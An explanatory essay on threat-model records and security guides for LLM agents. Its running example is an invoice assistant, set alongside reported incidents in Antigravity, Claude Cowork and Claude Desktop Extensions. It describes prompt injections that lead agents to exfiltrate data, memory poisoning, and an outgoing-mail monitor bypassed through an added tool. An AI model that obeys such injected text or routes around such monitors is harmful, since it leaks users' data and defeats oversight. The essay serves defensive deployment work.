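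A draft can also sound secure without containing anything a team could test. Shostack + Friends Blog reproduces an exchange in which a model reviewed a requirement that users should be able to add, view and remove items on a list. The model couldn't open the checklist it was supposed to apply, but it rewrote the requirement anyway so that a "privileged user" would do these things "securely".

These posts are undated, and some of their general doubts about language models now look too pessimistic. But even a very good model can't learn from the code that the clerk approves payments in a hurry on Fridays. Much of a session's value also comes from the conversation, as the same blog argues, because people notice a bad design while explaining it. A draft prepared in advance could easily cut that conversation short.

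It is probably better to hold the session before using a model. A model can then put the notes into the template, look for data flows that no listed threat covers, and compare the record with the code. A person should check every row, especially any statement that a control already exists. The team's test files also need care because they contain attacks, which a model will read if it reads the whole repository.

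### When a short process is not enough

If Mozilla's short assessment finds a high or maximum impact, the team should propose a fuller threat model and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. The impact is high if a problem would occupy a small team for two days to a week. A false payment of $88,000 could easily do that to an accounts department, so by Mozilla's standard the invoice assistant needs more than a two-hour session. The record shows where to look more closely, starting with the path from a supplier's email to a payment.

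An application that acts without approval needs even more work. If the assistant released payments itself, no clerk would catch what the other defences missed, and "accept" would rarely be a reasonable response.

Microsoft recommends splitting a system that is too large for one session into parts and modelling each part separately. That works less well when many agents pass text to one another. A group of $n$ agents has up to $n(n-1)$ one-way connections, so five agents can have 20 and ten can have 90. Each part may look safe alone even though one agent trusts a message that another wrote after reading a stranger's email. The team would need another session on the connections alone to decide which trust label each message carries and check whether the receiving agent handles the message accordingly.

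Some uses of a threat model call for more than a short process. Shostack advises teams to find out first what policies, laws or regulations require, then to consider the risk, and only then the time available. The threatware method takes three or four one-hour meetings and produces a longer document that lists every component, how it identifies its users, and the controls already in place. According to its documentation, businesses have used the template for hundreds of threat models, which have withstood audits in healthcare and finance. An auditor may well want to see the controls that already work, most of which a two-page record of threats leaves out.

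## The security guide and what it tells deployers

The threat-model record is for the people who build the invoice assistant. Suppose their company lets a subsidiary in Poland run its own copy. The code is identical, but the subsidiary has its own mail server, supplier records, clerk and account with the model provider, so any of the record's assumptions could be wrong there. The subsidiary's IT administrator did not attend the two-hour session and doesn't need to know the team's arguments about the memory. The security guide is for this administrator, and it has to cover which settings to choose, how to check that they work, and which attacks could still succeed.

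### How the guide differs from other documents

Four other documents cover nearby ground, and publishers often mix them on one page.

| Document | Main reader | Purpose | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-model record | The team that builds the application | Keeps threats, responses, owners and tests together | What to build, test and accept |
| Model or system card | People choosing a model | Reports how the provider tested a model and what it found | Which model to use |
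| Usage policy | Customers and users | Sets out which uses are allowed | Whether someone may use the software for a particular job |
| Vulnerability notice | Anyone running an affected version | Describes one flaw and its fix | Whether to update or switch something off now |
| Security guide | Deployers | Explains settings, checks and limits | Whether to run the application, and how to set it up |

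Anthropic's guide to deploying agents refers readers to the system card for evaluation details, but even a good card cannot cover the tools and permissions that a particular company adds, so deployers need the guide too. Anthropic points out that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a poorly configured harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) or an overly permissive tool.

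A usage policy works only on people who intend to follow it, so it won't stop an attacker, but it can still help with staff. Microsoft advises companies to update their acceptable use policies for AI and to teach users about attacks that rely on convincing fake text, voices and videos.

A vulnerability notice covers one flaw and soon goes out of date. If the flaw changes the advice, the builder also has to update the guide, or the next deployer will follow the old instructions.

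### Who is responsible for what

The model provider trains and runs the invoice assistant's model. The builder writes the application around it, including the monitor and the review screen. The deployer connects the application to a mailbox and supplier records, sets its permissions and decides who approves what.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, published the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in 2026. The framework's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application developer is accountable for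 guardrails, input validation and data access controls. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident procedure.

The rule is harder to follow than it looks. In the example, the developer controls access to the data and the deployer decides what access to allow, so if the chatbot can read too much, each can plausibly blame the other. CoSAI's table of accountability for each type of prompt lists retrieved documents as "Shared" when a customer builds on a rented platform, which breaks the rule for one of the main routes of indirect injection. The framework leaves the consequences of failure to contracts and regulation.

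Duties also depend on what a company buys. Microsoft generally assigns responsibility to whoever performs a task, but a provider may offer a security control as a setting for the customer. These settings are easy to neglect because the builder makes the control but the deployer decides whether it is on. Microsoft recommends starting with ready-made software, such as its own Copilot products, because it leaves customers with the least to secure. Microsoft sells those products, but its reasoning is sound. The subsidiary, for example, would have fewer duties if the parent company ran the assistant for it.

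The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) cites a much more detailed division of responsibility, a matrix that distributes 247 control objectives among five roles. One administrator in a small accounts department will not work through them all, so the builder's guide should pick out the few that depend on the deployer.

The approval of outgoing email shows how a safeguard can fail between parties. It works only if all mail passes through the monitor, and at the parent company the second developer tests that at every release. At the subsidiary, nobody does:

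- The model provider assumes that the application limits what the model can send.
- The builder assumes that the administrator has restricted the mail server, which the builder cannot access.
- The administrator assumes that the monitor covers all email, because the product description says the clerk approves every message.

A few months later, the administrator adds a tool that emails weekly reports and connects directly to the mail server. An injection makes the assistant send a supplier's bank details through the new tool, bypassing the monitor. All three parties did what they thought was their job. The guide could probably have prevented the leak with one sentence making the administrator responsible for the mail server.

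A similar gap exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. Tom's Hardware reports that the protocol's reference software kits can pass a user's input into commands without sanitising it, so applications are exposed if their developers rely on the kits to do this. Anthropic, which created the protocol, declined to patch it and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

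### What the guide contains

The guide should start with the intended uses, meaning those the builder designed for and tested, and then list the unsupported ones. For the invoice assistant, unsupported uses include releasing payments without approval and answering the public. The guide should also state which languages the tests covered. The builder tested the incoming-email filter only against attacks in English, and most of the subsidiary's suppliers write in Polish. Without that information, the administrator wouldn't know to consider having a person handle Polish emails at first or asking the builder for a new test.

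The guide should next list the sources the application treats as trusted. Labeling a source as trusted doesn't make it safe, so the guide also needs to specify what the deployer must do to keep each one trustworthy, such as allowing only staff to edit supplier records.

Default permissions need to be specific enough to compare with the real system, such as "reads one mailbox, cannot delete messages" rather than "limited access to email." The guide should also explain how to narrow these permissions. For example, a subsidiary that only wants payment proposals could turn off replies, which removes the email risk and much of the setup.

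Some settings weaken protection in ways that can be hard to predict. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's operating guide for its coding agent Codex, has a "Dangerous settings" section for two options with "dangerously" in their names, but ordinary-looking settings can matter as much. If an administrator turns on network access for commands, Codex allows unrestricted outgoing connections unless the administrator also turns on a separate proxy, which is off by default. Choosing full access also switches web search from a stored index to live pages. A guide should list each of these side effects beside the setting that causes it.

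Telling approvers to "review carefully" is too vague to be useful. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to limit the agent's access and to review the details before confirming an action. The invoice assistant's guide can be more exact and tell approvers to compare the recipient's address with the supplier record and the amount with the purchase order, and to ignore any explanation in the supplier's email. If something looks wrong, they should phone the supplier on the number in the record, because a number in the email may belong to the attacker.

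Isolation and network limits determine what a misled agent can reach. The assistant needs to contact the model provider, the mail server and the supplier database, and the administrator can block everything else. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* similarly advises allowing Codex only the domains and methods a task needs.

Anthropic's deployment guide acknowledges that such a list still leaves gaps. An agent can send data to any domain on the list. The proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox also relies by default on the hostname that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code inside the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

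Passwords and keys are safer outside the agent's environment. Anthropic recommends a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without holding them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a case where one key must be readable by code the agent writes. OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments, so a thief could do little else with it.

Deployers need to set up logging before anything goes wrong. Codex can record each tool decision and whether a person or the configuration made it, but exporting these records is off by default. The command-line version also can't send them to the company's log server when network access is off. The invoice assistant's guide should name the log, the person who reads it and the warning signs to look for, such as blocked attempts to send email, requests for tools the task doesn't need, or several suppliers changing their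 receipt address in one week.

After a suspected injection, the order of the steps is important. An administrator's first instinct may be to delete the email, which would destroy the evidence and leave any note the assistant had saved from it. The guide might give these steps:

1. Pause the assistant.
2. Save the email, the full context and the logs.
3. Revoke any credentials the assistant could have exposed.
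4. Hold payments and emails that the clerk has approved since the suspicious message arrived.
5. Remove memory entries that came from the message.
6. Tell the builder, and warn any supplier whose details may have leaked.

A security guide should describe a defence's known limits as concretely as its protections. Chang and colleagues suggest that builders describe the kinds of attack a defence covers in the terms deployers use for the threats they face. An administrator could then see at once, for example, that nobody has tested the defence against attacks split across several messages.

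Deployers need a private address for reporting flaws and a list of what to send. Anthropic directs people who find a flaw in Claude Code, its coding agent, to a programme on the reporting platform HackerOne. The company asks for detailed steps to reproduce the flaw and time to fix it before anyone makes it public. Reports of prompt injection may contain a working attack, so no AI agent should process the mailbox that receives them.

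Last, the guide needs a date and the versions of the application and model it covers. Without these, the administrator can't tell whether the advice still applies.

### Three publishers' guides

Anthropic's security page for Claude Code covers more of these contents than most, but a deployer who skims its list of protections could wrongly believe that a person approves every sensitive operation. Claude Code has two main permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks a person before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions instead and blocks those it judges unsafe. Auto mode is now the default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, yet the page explains several protections only for Manual mode.

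Anthropic has also corrected the page in ways that matter to deployers.

| Subject | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files in Manual mode | Claude Code can write only inside the folder where it started, unless the user permits more | The boundary is a permission prompt, and an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can |
| Blocking web commands | A deny rule blocks them entirely | A deny rule matches the command as written, and network isolation does not depend on the wording |
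| Listing connected tools | The allowed MCP servers are in the project's settings | The project file does not show every server a session can load |

In each case, the newer version replaces a reassuring statement with a more accurate one. A company that based its internal rules on the earlier version would rely on boundaries weaker than it thinks.

Anthropic leaves several security tasks to deployers. It reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit any MCP server's security. Companies that host sessions on their own infrastructure are responsible for isolation, outgoing connections and the credentials for their code. The security page tells users to report suspicious behaviour with a feedback command, but neither it nor the deployment guide gives steps for containing an attack.

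OpenAI's guide to Codex is the closest of these to an administrator's manual. It lists the exact settings for common aims, with their effects, and includes a command that shows what happens when a program runs inside the sandbox, so administrators can test the restriction instead of trusting the description. The guide also states that its check against DNS rebinding (tricking a program into connecting to an internal machine through an outside name) reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Deployers who expect such attacks need to block them at a lower level of the network.

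The best advice in OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for builders, is to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, which have the most authority, and to pass only fixed fields between steps, since free text can carry an injection from one step to the next. The guide also recommends that users approve every operation by an MCP tool, including reads. On its alignment blog, however, OpenAI says that constant approval greatly reduces productivity, and describes a second agent that assesses requests to leave the Codex sandbox. Each position is defensible for some systems, but a deployer who reads only one of these pages won't learn about the disagreement.

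Much of the guide is also out of date, though its advice about untrusted text remains good. It covers Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and tells readers to use GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and to run evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled Agent Builder and its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, and the original versions of both models to leave the API on 11 December. OpenAI has filed the guide under "Legacy APIs", which is a useful warning, but readers may not notice it.

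Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* assumes that some attacks will succeed. It recommends several layers of defence, short-lived privileges and, as the last safeguard, human confirmation of risky actions. It also describes the drawbacks, including delays, false alarms and continual tuning. Most of these defences, such as monitoring an agent's plan for deviations, have to be built into the application, so the subsidiary's administrator couldn't add them to a finished product. Microsoft (2025) separately describes how it layers such defences in its own products.

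| Guide | Main help for deployers | Left to the deployer | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code security and deployment pages | Permission modes, isolation methods and their limits, credentials, reporting flaws | Choice of isolation, trust in MCP servers, security of self-hosted sessions | Steps for containing an attack |
| OpenAI, Codex guide | Defaults, dangerous settings, a sandbox test, log events | Turning on log export, protection against hostile DNS | Steps for containing an attack, a route for reporting flaws |
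| OpenAI, *Safety in building agents* | Handling untrusted text, fixed output fields, tool approvals | Deciding what access each agent gets | Instructions for isolation, incident steps, a route for reporting flaws |
| Microsoft, indirect injection guidance | Layers of defence and their drawbacks | Choosing and configuring every layer | Product settings, checks to run, a route for reporting flaws |

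The most common gap is guidance on what to do after an attack, even though all three publishers accept that some attacks will succeed. OpenAI's newer page on sandbox security does include one step, revoking credentials immediately if exposure is suspected. None of the guides has much detail on how an approver can recognize a bad request, perhaps because general-purpose tools have no typical request. An invoice assistant does have typical requests, so its builder can describe what a bad one looks like.

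### From the record to the guide

Copying the record's row for each threat into a guide would not help the administrator much. The builder's tests exercise the code, which is the same at both companies, so the administrator's checks should exercise the parts that differ. The product details and setting names in the three extracts below are invented.

The row on leaked bank details becomes an instruction about the mail server:

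> The assistant sends an email only after your clerk has approved its exact recipient, text and attachments. This works only if your mail server accepts the assistant's mail solely from the monitor and blocks every other account that the assistant or its tools can use. To check this, you can try to send a message from the assistant's machine to your own mailbox without using the monitor. The server must refuse it. You should repeat this test whenever you add a tool. If the message arrives, you should turn off "Supplier replies" and remove the new tool until you have fixed the server.

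The row on false notes becomes a choice about the memory:

> The assistant remembers where each supplier wants receipts sent. It takes these addresses from suppliers' emails, so an attacker can propose a false one. Leave "Confirm memory changes" on. This protection fails if your clerk confirms a false address. If you don't need the memory, turn off "Supplier memory". To check the protection, create a test supplier with a receipt address. From a mailbox you control, send an email giving a different receipt address for that supplier, then reject the proposed change. Start a new session and request a receipt. The draft must use the original address.

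The row on data at the model provider needs the most rewriting, because the record marks the risk as accepted:

> The assistant sends emails, attachments and supplier records to the model provider. The builder's retention setting does not apply to your account, so you should set "Data retention" in your provider account to 30 days or less. You should compare the setting with your contract after setup and every quarter. A breach at the provider could still expose up to 30 days of email, and someone with authority over your company's data must accept this risk in writing before you connect a live mailbox.

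The parent company's finance manager accepted that risk for the parent company only. The subsidiary has different suppliers and may have made them different promises, so it has to decide for itself. The check is also weaker than the other two because it confirms only the account's settings. The administrator can't run a test that proves the provider has deleted the data.

How often deployers should repeat these checks depends on how often the system changes. For agents whose actions people approve or supervise, CoSAI calls for quarterly tests of the human override mechanisms, with documented results. The mail server extract ties the check to changes in the system, because a tool added the day after a quarterly check would go unchecked for nearly three months.

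### Why a safe default is better than an instruction

An instruction protects a system only if somebody finds it, understands it and acts on it. A safe default protects the system even if nobody opens the guide. Suppose a guide contains five essential instructions, and a deployer has a 90% chance of following each one, independently of the others. The chance of following all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

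so about four deployments in ten would be missing at least one protection. If the builder made four of the five into defaults, and nobody changed them, only one in ten would be.

Defaults can also reduce the work that instructions create. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, because the agent could work freely within fixed boundaries. A person who sees fewer prompts has more time to read each one, though the reduction isn't evidence that the sandbox stopped any attacks.

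People will turn off a default if it is too inconvenient. Codex has an option, "yolo" for short, that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Companies can make defaults harder to remove. Claude Code supports centrally managed settings and a way to block or record changes during a session, and OpenAI uses managed configuration for its own deployment of Codex.

Sometimes no default is safe in every respect. Codex keeps log export off by default, which keeps prompts and source code private but leaves a company with less evidence after an attack. The builder has to choose a default and explain the consequence. When the right setting depends on the deployer, as with the mail server, the builder can prevent the application from starting until the check has passed. The invoice assistant could itself try to send the forbidden email at startup and keep replies off if the message got through.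 The extract on the mail server would then need only a sentence or two.

### What to withhold

Attackers will read the guide, since anyone can pose as a prospective customer and ask for a copy. The threat model already assumes that they know the assistant's design, so no protection should depend on keeping the guide secret. The builder can still leave out details that would make an attack easier.

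A detail belongs in the guide if a deployer would act differently because of it. The administrator needs to know how often attacks got past the filter in testing, because this affects how carefully the clerk must check. The text of the successful attacks wouldn't change what the administrator does, but it would give a criminal a tested starting point. For the same reason, the guide should leave out the filter's scores and exact thresholds, and the steps for exploiting a flaw the builder hasn't fixed. If a deployer's own testers need the attacks, the builder can share them privately.

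An unfixed flaw is harder to handle, because deployers remain exposed if the builder says nothing. The builder can usually tell them how to protect themselves without revealing how the attack works, for example by advising them to turn off the supplier memory until the next version.

Disclosing a defence's known limits helps administrators more than attackers. Telling readers that nobody tested the filter in Polish gives attackers an idea, but an attacker could try a Polish email in a minute anyway. Without the warning, the administrator might not discover the gap until money was missing. Publishing a defence's rules can also be reasonable. OpenAI has put the default policy for its automatic reviewer in Codex's public code repository, where both attackers and the companies that depend on it can study it.

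## Whether security documentation makes deployment safer

The subsidiary's administrator now has a guide to the invoice assistant. Before it can prevent a leak or a false payment, five things have to be true:

1. The guide describes the software accurately.
2. The administrator and the clerk read the parts that concern them.
3. They are able to do what it recommends.
4. They do it, and keep doing it.
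5. Doing it reduces the harm from attacks.

If any of these steps fails, the guide has no effect. Researchers have studied some of the steps separately, but mostly with programmers and users of coding agents, so the findings only partly apply to an accounts department.

### Accuracy

Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built around AI agents, in November 2025. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reports that Google's documentation gave the wrong location for the one folder outside a project that the agent could reach. A setting that should have kept the agent from writing outside the project did not stop it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a similar failure. Many developers keep passwords in files that a project excludes from version control. Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from opening these files, but the agent printed one with a terminal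 command.

An administrator who had studied Google's pages would have believed that two protections worked when they didn't. This is a good reason for a guide to include checks, since a failed check shows that the description is wrong.

Guidance also goes out of date. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021) cites an analysis that found some online resources on secure programming were outdated and some had no concrete examples.

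### Reading

In 2016 Acar and colleagues surveyed 295 developers of Google Play apps and ran a laboratory study with 54 Android developers. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. But *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) reports that the Stack Overflow users also produced the most functional code, while official documentation led to more secure code that worked less well. A security guide that competes with forum answers therefore also has to help readers get the software working, because an administrator on a deadline may reasonably prefer an answer that works.

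Search ranking also affects what people read. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure code examples reached the top of Google's search results and attracted more clicks. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) cites an experiment in which re-ranking the results significantly improved security. If the subsidiary's mail server rejects a message from the assistant, the administrator will probably search for the error, and the top result may explain how to let the message through. The builder could put the correct advice in the error message.

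Two experiments described in *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) support the idea that security documentation makes deployment safer. In one, Gorski and colleagues added security information to the official documentation of a programming interface, either as code comments or as a separate section. The additions had a significant effect, and nobody in the control group, which used the standard documentation, implemented the security feature correctly. The participants were students with little programming experience, so the result may apply fairly well to an administrator who is new to LLMs. However, the failure of the entire control group suggests that the standard documentation lacked something essential, so the experiment is better evidence for filling a gap than for adding a guide to adequate documentation.

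In the other experiment, programmers who used an insecure cryptography function in Python saw a warning with a safer alternative and example code. Most participants took the advice and improved their code. A similar warning beside the assistant's "Confirm memory changes" switch would reach an administrator who never opened the guide.

These experiments all measured code, usually written over a short period. Deployers configure someone else's product and run it for months, and the experiments don't show whether people keep following the advice for that long.

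### Being able to act

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that a prompt injection could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. Anthropic's documentation already described this kind of risk. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used or accessed data unexpectedly, as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. A specialist watching a single session might manage that, but most people delegate work to an agent so that they don't have to watch it.

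According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025), Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue, then confirmed within days that such flaws were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on Cowork, Anthropic's new agent for everyday office work. Cowork's users are even less likely to recognise a suspicious file upload. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic responded with updates to restrict file access. These updates are a much better remedy than the original advice because they don't require users to be vigilant.

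People who understand a risk may still fail to avoid it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* cites work by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which programmers who understood the security concepts did not always produce secure solutions. In a follow-up study, copying and pasting code improved security. The effect of copying presumably depends on what people copy, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the Stack Overflow one. Together, the findings suggest that a guide should give the administrator exact settings to copy instead of principles to apply.

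### Following the advice every day

Some instructions, such as restricting the mail server, only have to be followed once, while others, such as reading each email before approving it, have to be followed hundreds of times a week. The best data on the repeated kind comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. They could still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. More worryingly, 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

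Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

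| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

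Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product, and it did not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the same study. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own files may do better. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to make them look routine.

If the invoice assistant's clerk performed like the testers late in a session, the clerk would approve 19 out of 20 altered payments. The clerk has some advantages, since the screen shows the purchase order amount beside the proposed one and a payment is easier to judge than a shell command. People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections are probably disagreements about the work rather than caught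 mistakes.

The company can measure how often the clerk catches altered items, because its threat-model record calls for adding five of them to the queue each month. A clerk with a 13.6% chance of catching each one would catch all five about once in 20,000 months, so the check would reveal that level of inattention almost immediately. But even a clerk who catches 90% would miss at least one in about four months out of ten. One miss is therefore a reason to review the screen and the workload before blaming the clerk.

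### Whether the action reduces harm

A deployer may follow a recommendation fully and gain little from it. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents, with and without automatic review of the agent's actions.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
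| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models at the time | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Turning on review cut the success rate of attacks in Codex by more than two thirds. It could make little difference in Claude Code, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks. The attacks were not adapted to any of the models in the table, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, the results show that the same instruction can help a lot in one product and very little in another, which is another reason for a guide to name the version it covers.

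Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more relevant to deployers than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode would look safer than it is.

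### Documentation as a way of shifting blame

Critics object that a vendor can document a flaw, leave it unfixed and then blame the customer. Two recent disputes illustrate this.

Mindgard reported a flaw in Antigravity to Google on 19 November 2025, the day after the tool's release. A malicious project could make the agent install code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after a reinstall. Google closed the report two days later as intended behaviour, with a link to its list of known issues. According to Willison, Google was working on fixes for the issues on that list, but reports of them did not qualify for a reward.

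Mindgard replied that its flaw wasn't on the list. One entry covered data theft through injection. The other covered running commands, but only when the user had allowed the agent to run some automatically. Google invited reports about the stricter setting, and Mindgard's attack worked under that setting. Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the entry on data theft without announcing the change. Mindgard published its complaint that day, and Google then said it had passed the flaw to the product team, which would decide whether to fix it.

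A list of known issues can also discourage private reports. PromptArmor found another way to steal data through Antigravity and published it without telling Google first, explaining that Google had already said it knew about such risks. Attackers could read about the method before Google could respond.

The other dispute concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Claude to programs on a user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the security firm LayerX found a way for a calendar event to run an attacker's code on the machine. The extensions run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which extensions to install and what to permit. A spokesperson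 added that the attack required the user to have allowed the tools to run without prompts, and compared the extensions to other third-party software.

LayerX researcher Roy Paz complained that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, yet their providers don't consider themselves responsible when an attacker exploits that access. He called for a shared-responsibility model that makes clear who secures what.

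Anthropic's comparison is partly right, since no vendor can protect a user who installs a powerful program and turns off its permission prompts. But an ordinary program does what its developer wrote, while a stranger who sends a calendar invitation may control what these extensions do, which the user never agreed to.

The Antigravity dispute also shows that researchers can use a vendor's documentation to challenge its decisions. Because Google had documented which setting its exclusion covered, Mindgard could argue that Google was wrong to close its report. If a vendor publishes nothing, researchers cannot make that kind of argument, and deployers get no warning from it.

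### When an exclusion is fair

An exclusion seems fair if deployers can see it before they rely on the product, they can act on it, and the default is safe for those who never read it. The invoice assistant's guide rules out releasing payments without approval. The administrator can read this before installation and comply by leaving approval on, which is the default.

Google's exclusions for Antigravity were partly visible. The tool warns new users that an agent may leak data, but the detailed list of exclusions was on a site for people who report bugs. Deployers could do little about the flaw Mindgard found, because Mindgard could not identify a setting that prevented it. Users could decline to trust a project, but then Antigravity's AI features would not work. The recommended defaults also let the model decide when a command needed a person's approval. The exclusion therefore fails the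 last two conditions.

The desktop extensions are harder to judge. Users can decline to install them or keep the prompts on, and by Anthropic's account the dangerous configuration required a deliberate choice. But Anthropic stated the exclusion in a reply to a researcher, where few users would see it, and the default relies on users to refuse dangerous requests. Testers in one experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands, so prompts are hard to treat as much of a safeguard. A sandbox around each extension would make the exclusion much easier to defend.

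### What the rules require

Three sets of European rules cover information for deployers or users, and they apply to different applications.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but only for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose and limitations, the level of cybersecurity they have tested, any known circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make a model err, though it doesn't name prompt injection. Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to the instructions, so guidance in them can become legally binding.

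These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone category includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. A model that screens job applications would normally qualify, while an assistant that reads invoices probably would not.

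The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a network or another device. Manufacturers must tell users about the product's intended purpose, secure setup, updates, the end of support, a contact for reporting flaws, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. An exclusion like Google's would probably belong in that information. The act also requires a secure default configuration, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. As adopted in 2024, it applies in full from 11 December 2027. It would cover an invoice assistant sold for installation on customers' servers, but generally not one that a company wrote for its own use, or a purely online service that isn't part of another product.

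The standards body ETSI has the broadest rules. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, covers any AI system intended for deployment, including generative AI, and excludes only systems built purely for research. A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the system operator, who must tell the end users. For the invoice assistant, the warning would pass from the builder to the subsidiary and then to the clerk. The operator must also give users accessible guidance on the system's limitations and likely failures.

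| Rule | LLM applications covered | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected software supplied commercially in the EU | 11 December 2027 |
| EN 304 223 | Any deployed AI system | Adopted 8 December 2025, with national adoption due by 30 September 2026 |

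EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. It requires ("shall") developers to tell operators about an unresolved threat, but only recommends ("should") including a detailed description, the possible impact and recommended actions, so a developer could arguably comply with one vague sentence about prompt injection.

One of ETSI's less prominent requirements may help more. When human oversight is used to control a risk, developers or operators must verify the technical measures that support it. The monthly test of the clerk is a reasonable way to do that, and probably few companies that rely on an approval button have tried anything similar.

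### A study of guides and incidents

No study has measured whether a security guide reduces incidents in LLM applications, and OWASP's incident data includes no comparison of deployers with and without a guide.

A builder with many customers could test whether a security guide makes deployments safer by assigning customers at random to four groups. Each group would get either the ordinary documentation or a full security guide, and either ordinary or safe defaults. Comparing the two groups with safe defaults would show how much the guide adds when the defaults are already safe. Everyone in an organisation would have to be in the same group, since colleagues share documents. Every customer would still receive urgent warnings, and those without the guide would get it when the study ended.

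Counting real incidents would take an enormous sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

organisations on each side of the comparison. If 2% of deployments had a serious incident each year and the guide halved that, $n$ would be about 2,300. Reported incidents would also be misleading, because a guide that teaches people to read their logs will make them report more attacks.

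Harmless planted attacks avoid both problems. With each organisation's consent, the researchers would send its assistant emails that try to make it contact a test address or propose a test payment. If these attacks succeeded against 30% of organisations without the guide and 15% with it, about 120 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could also record who opened the guide, which settings they changed, whether they ran the checks, and whether the clerk approved the test payment. If the guide made no difference, these records would help show whether people had ignored it, misunderstood it, or followed advice that didn't work. But organisations that agree to planted attacks are probably more careful than most, so the study could overestimate how many deployers would read a guide.
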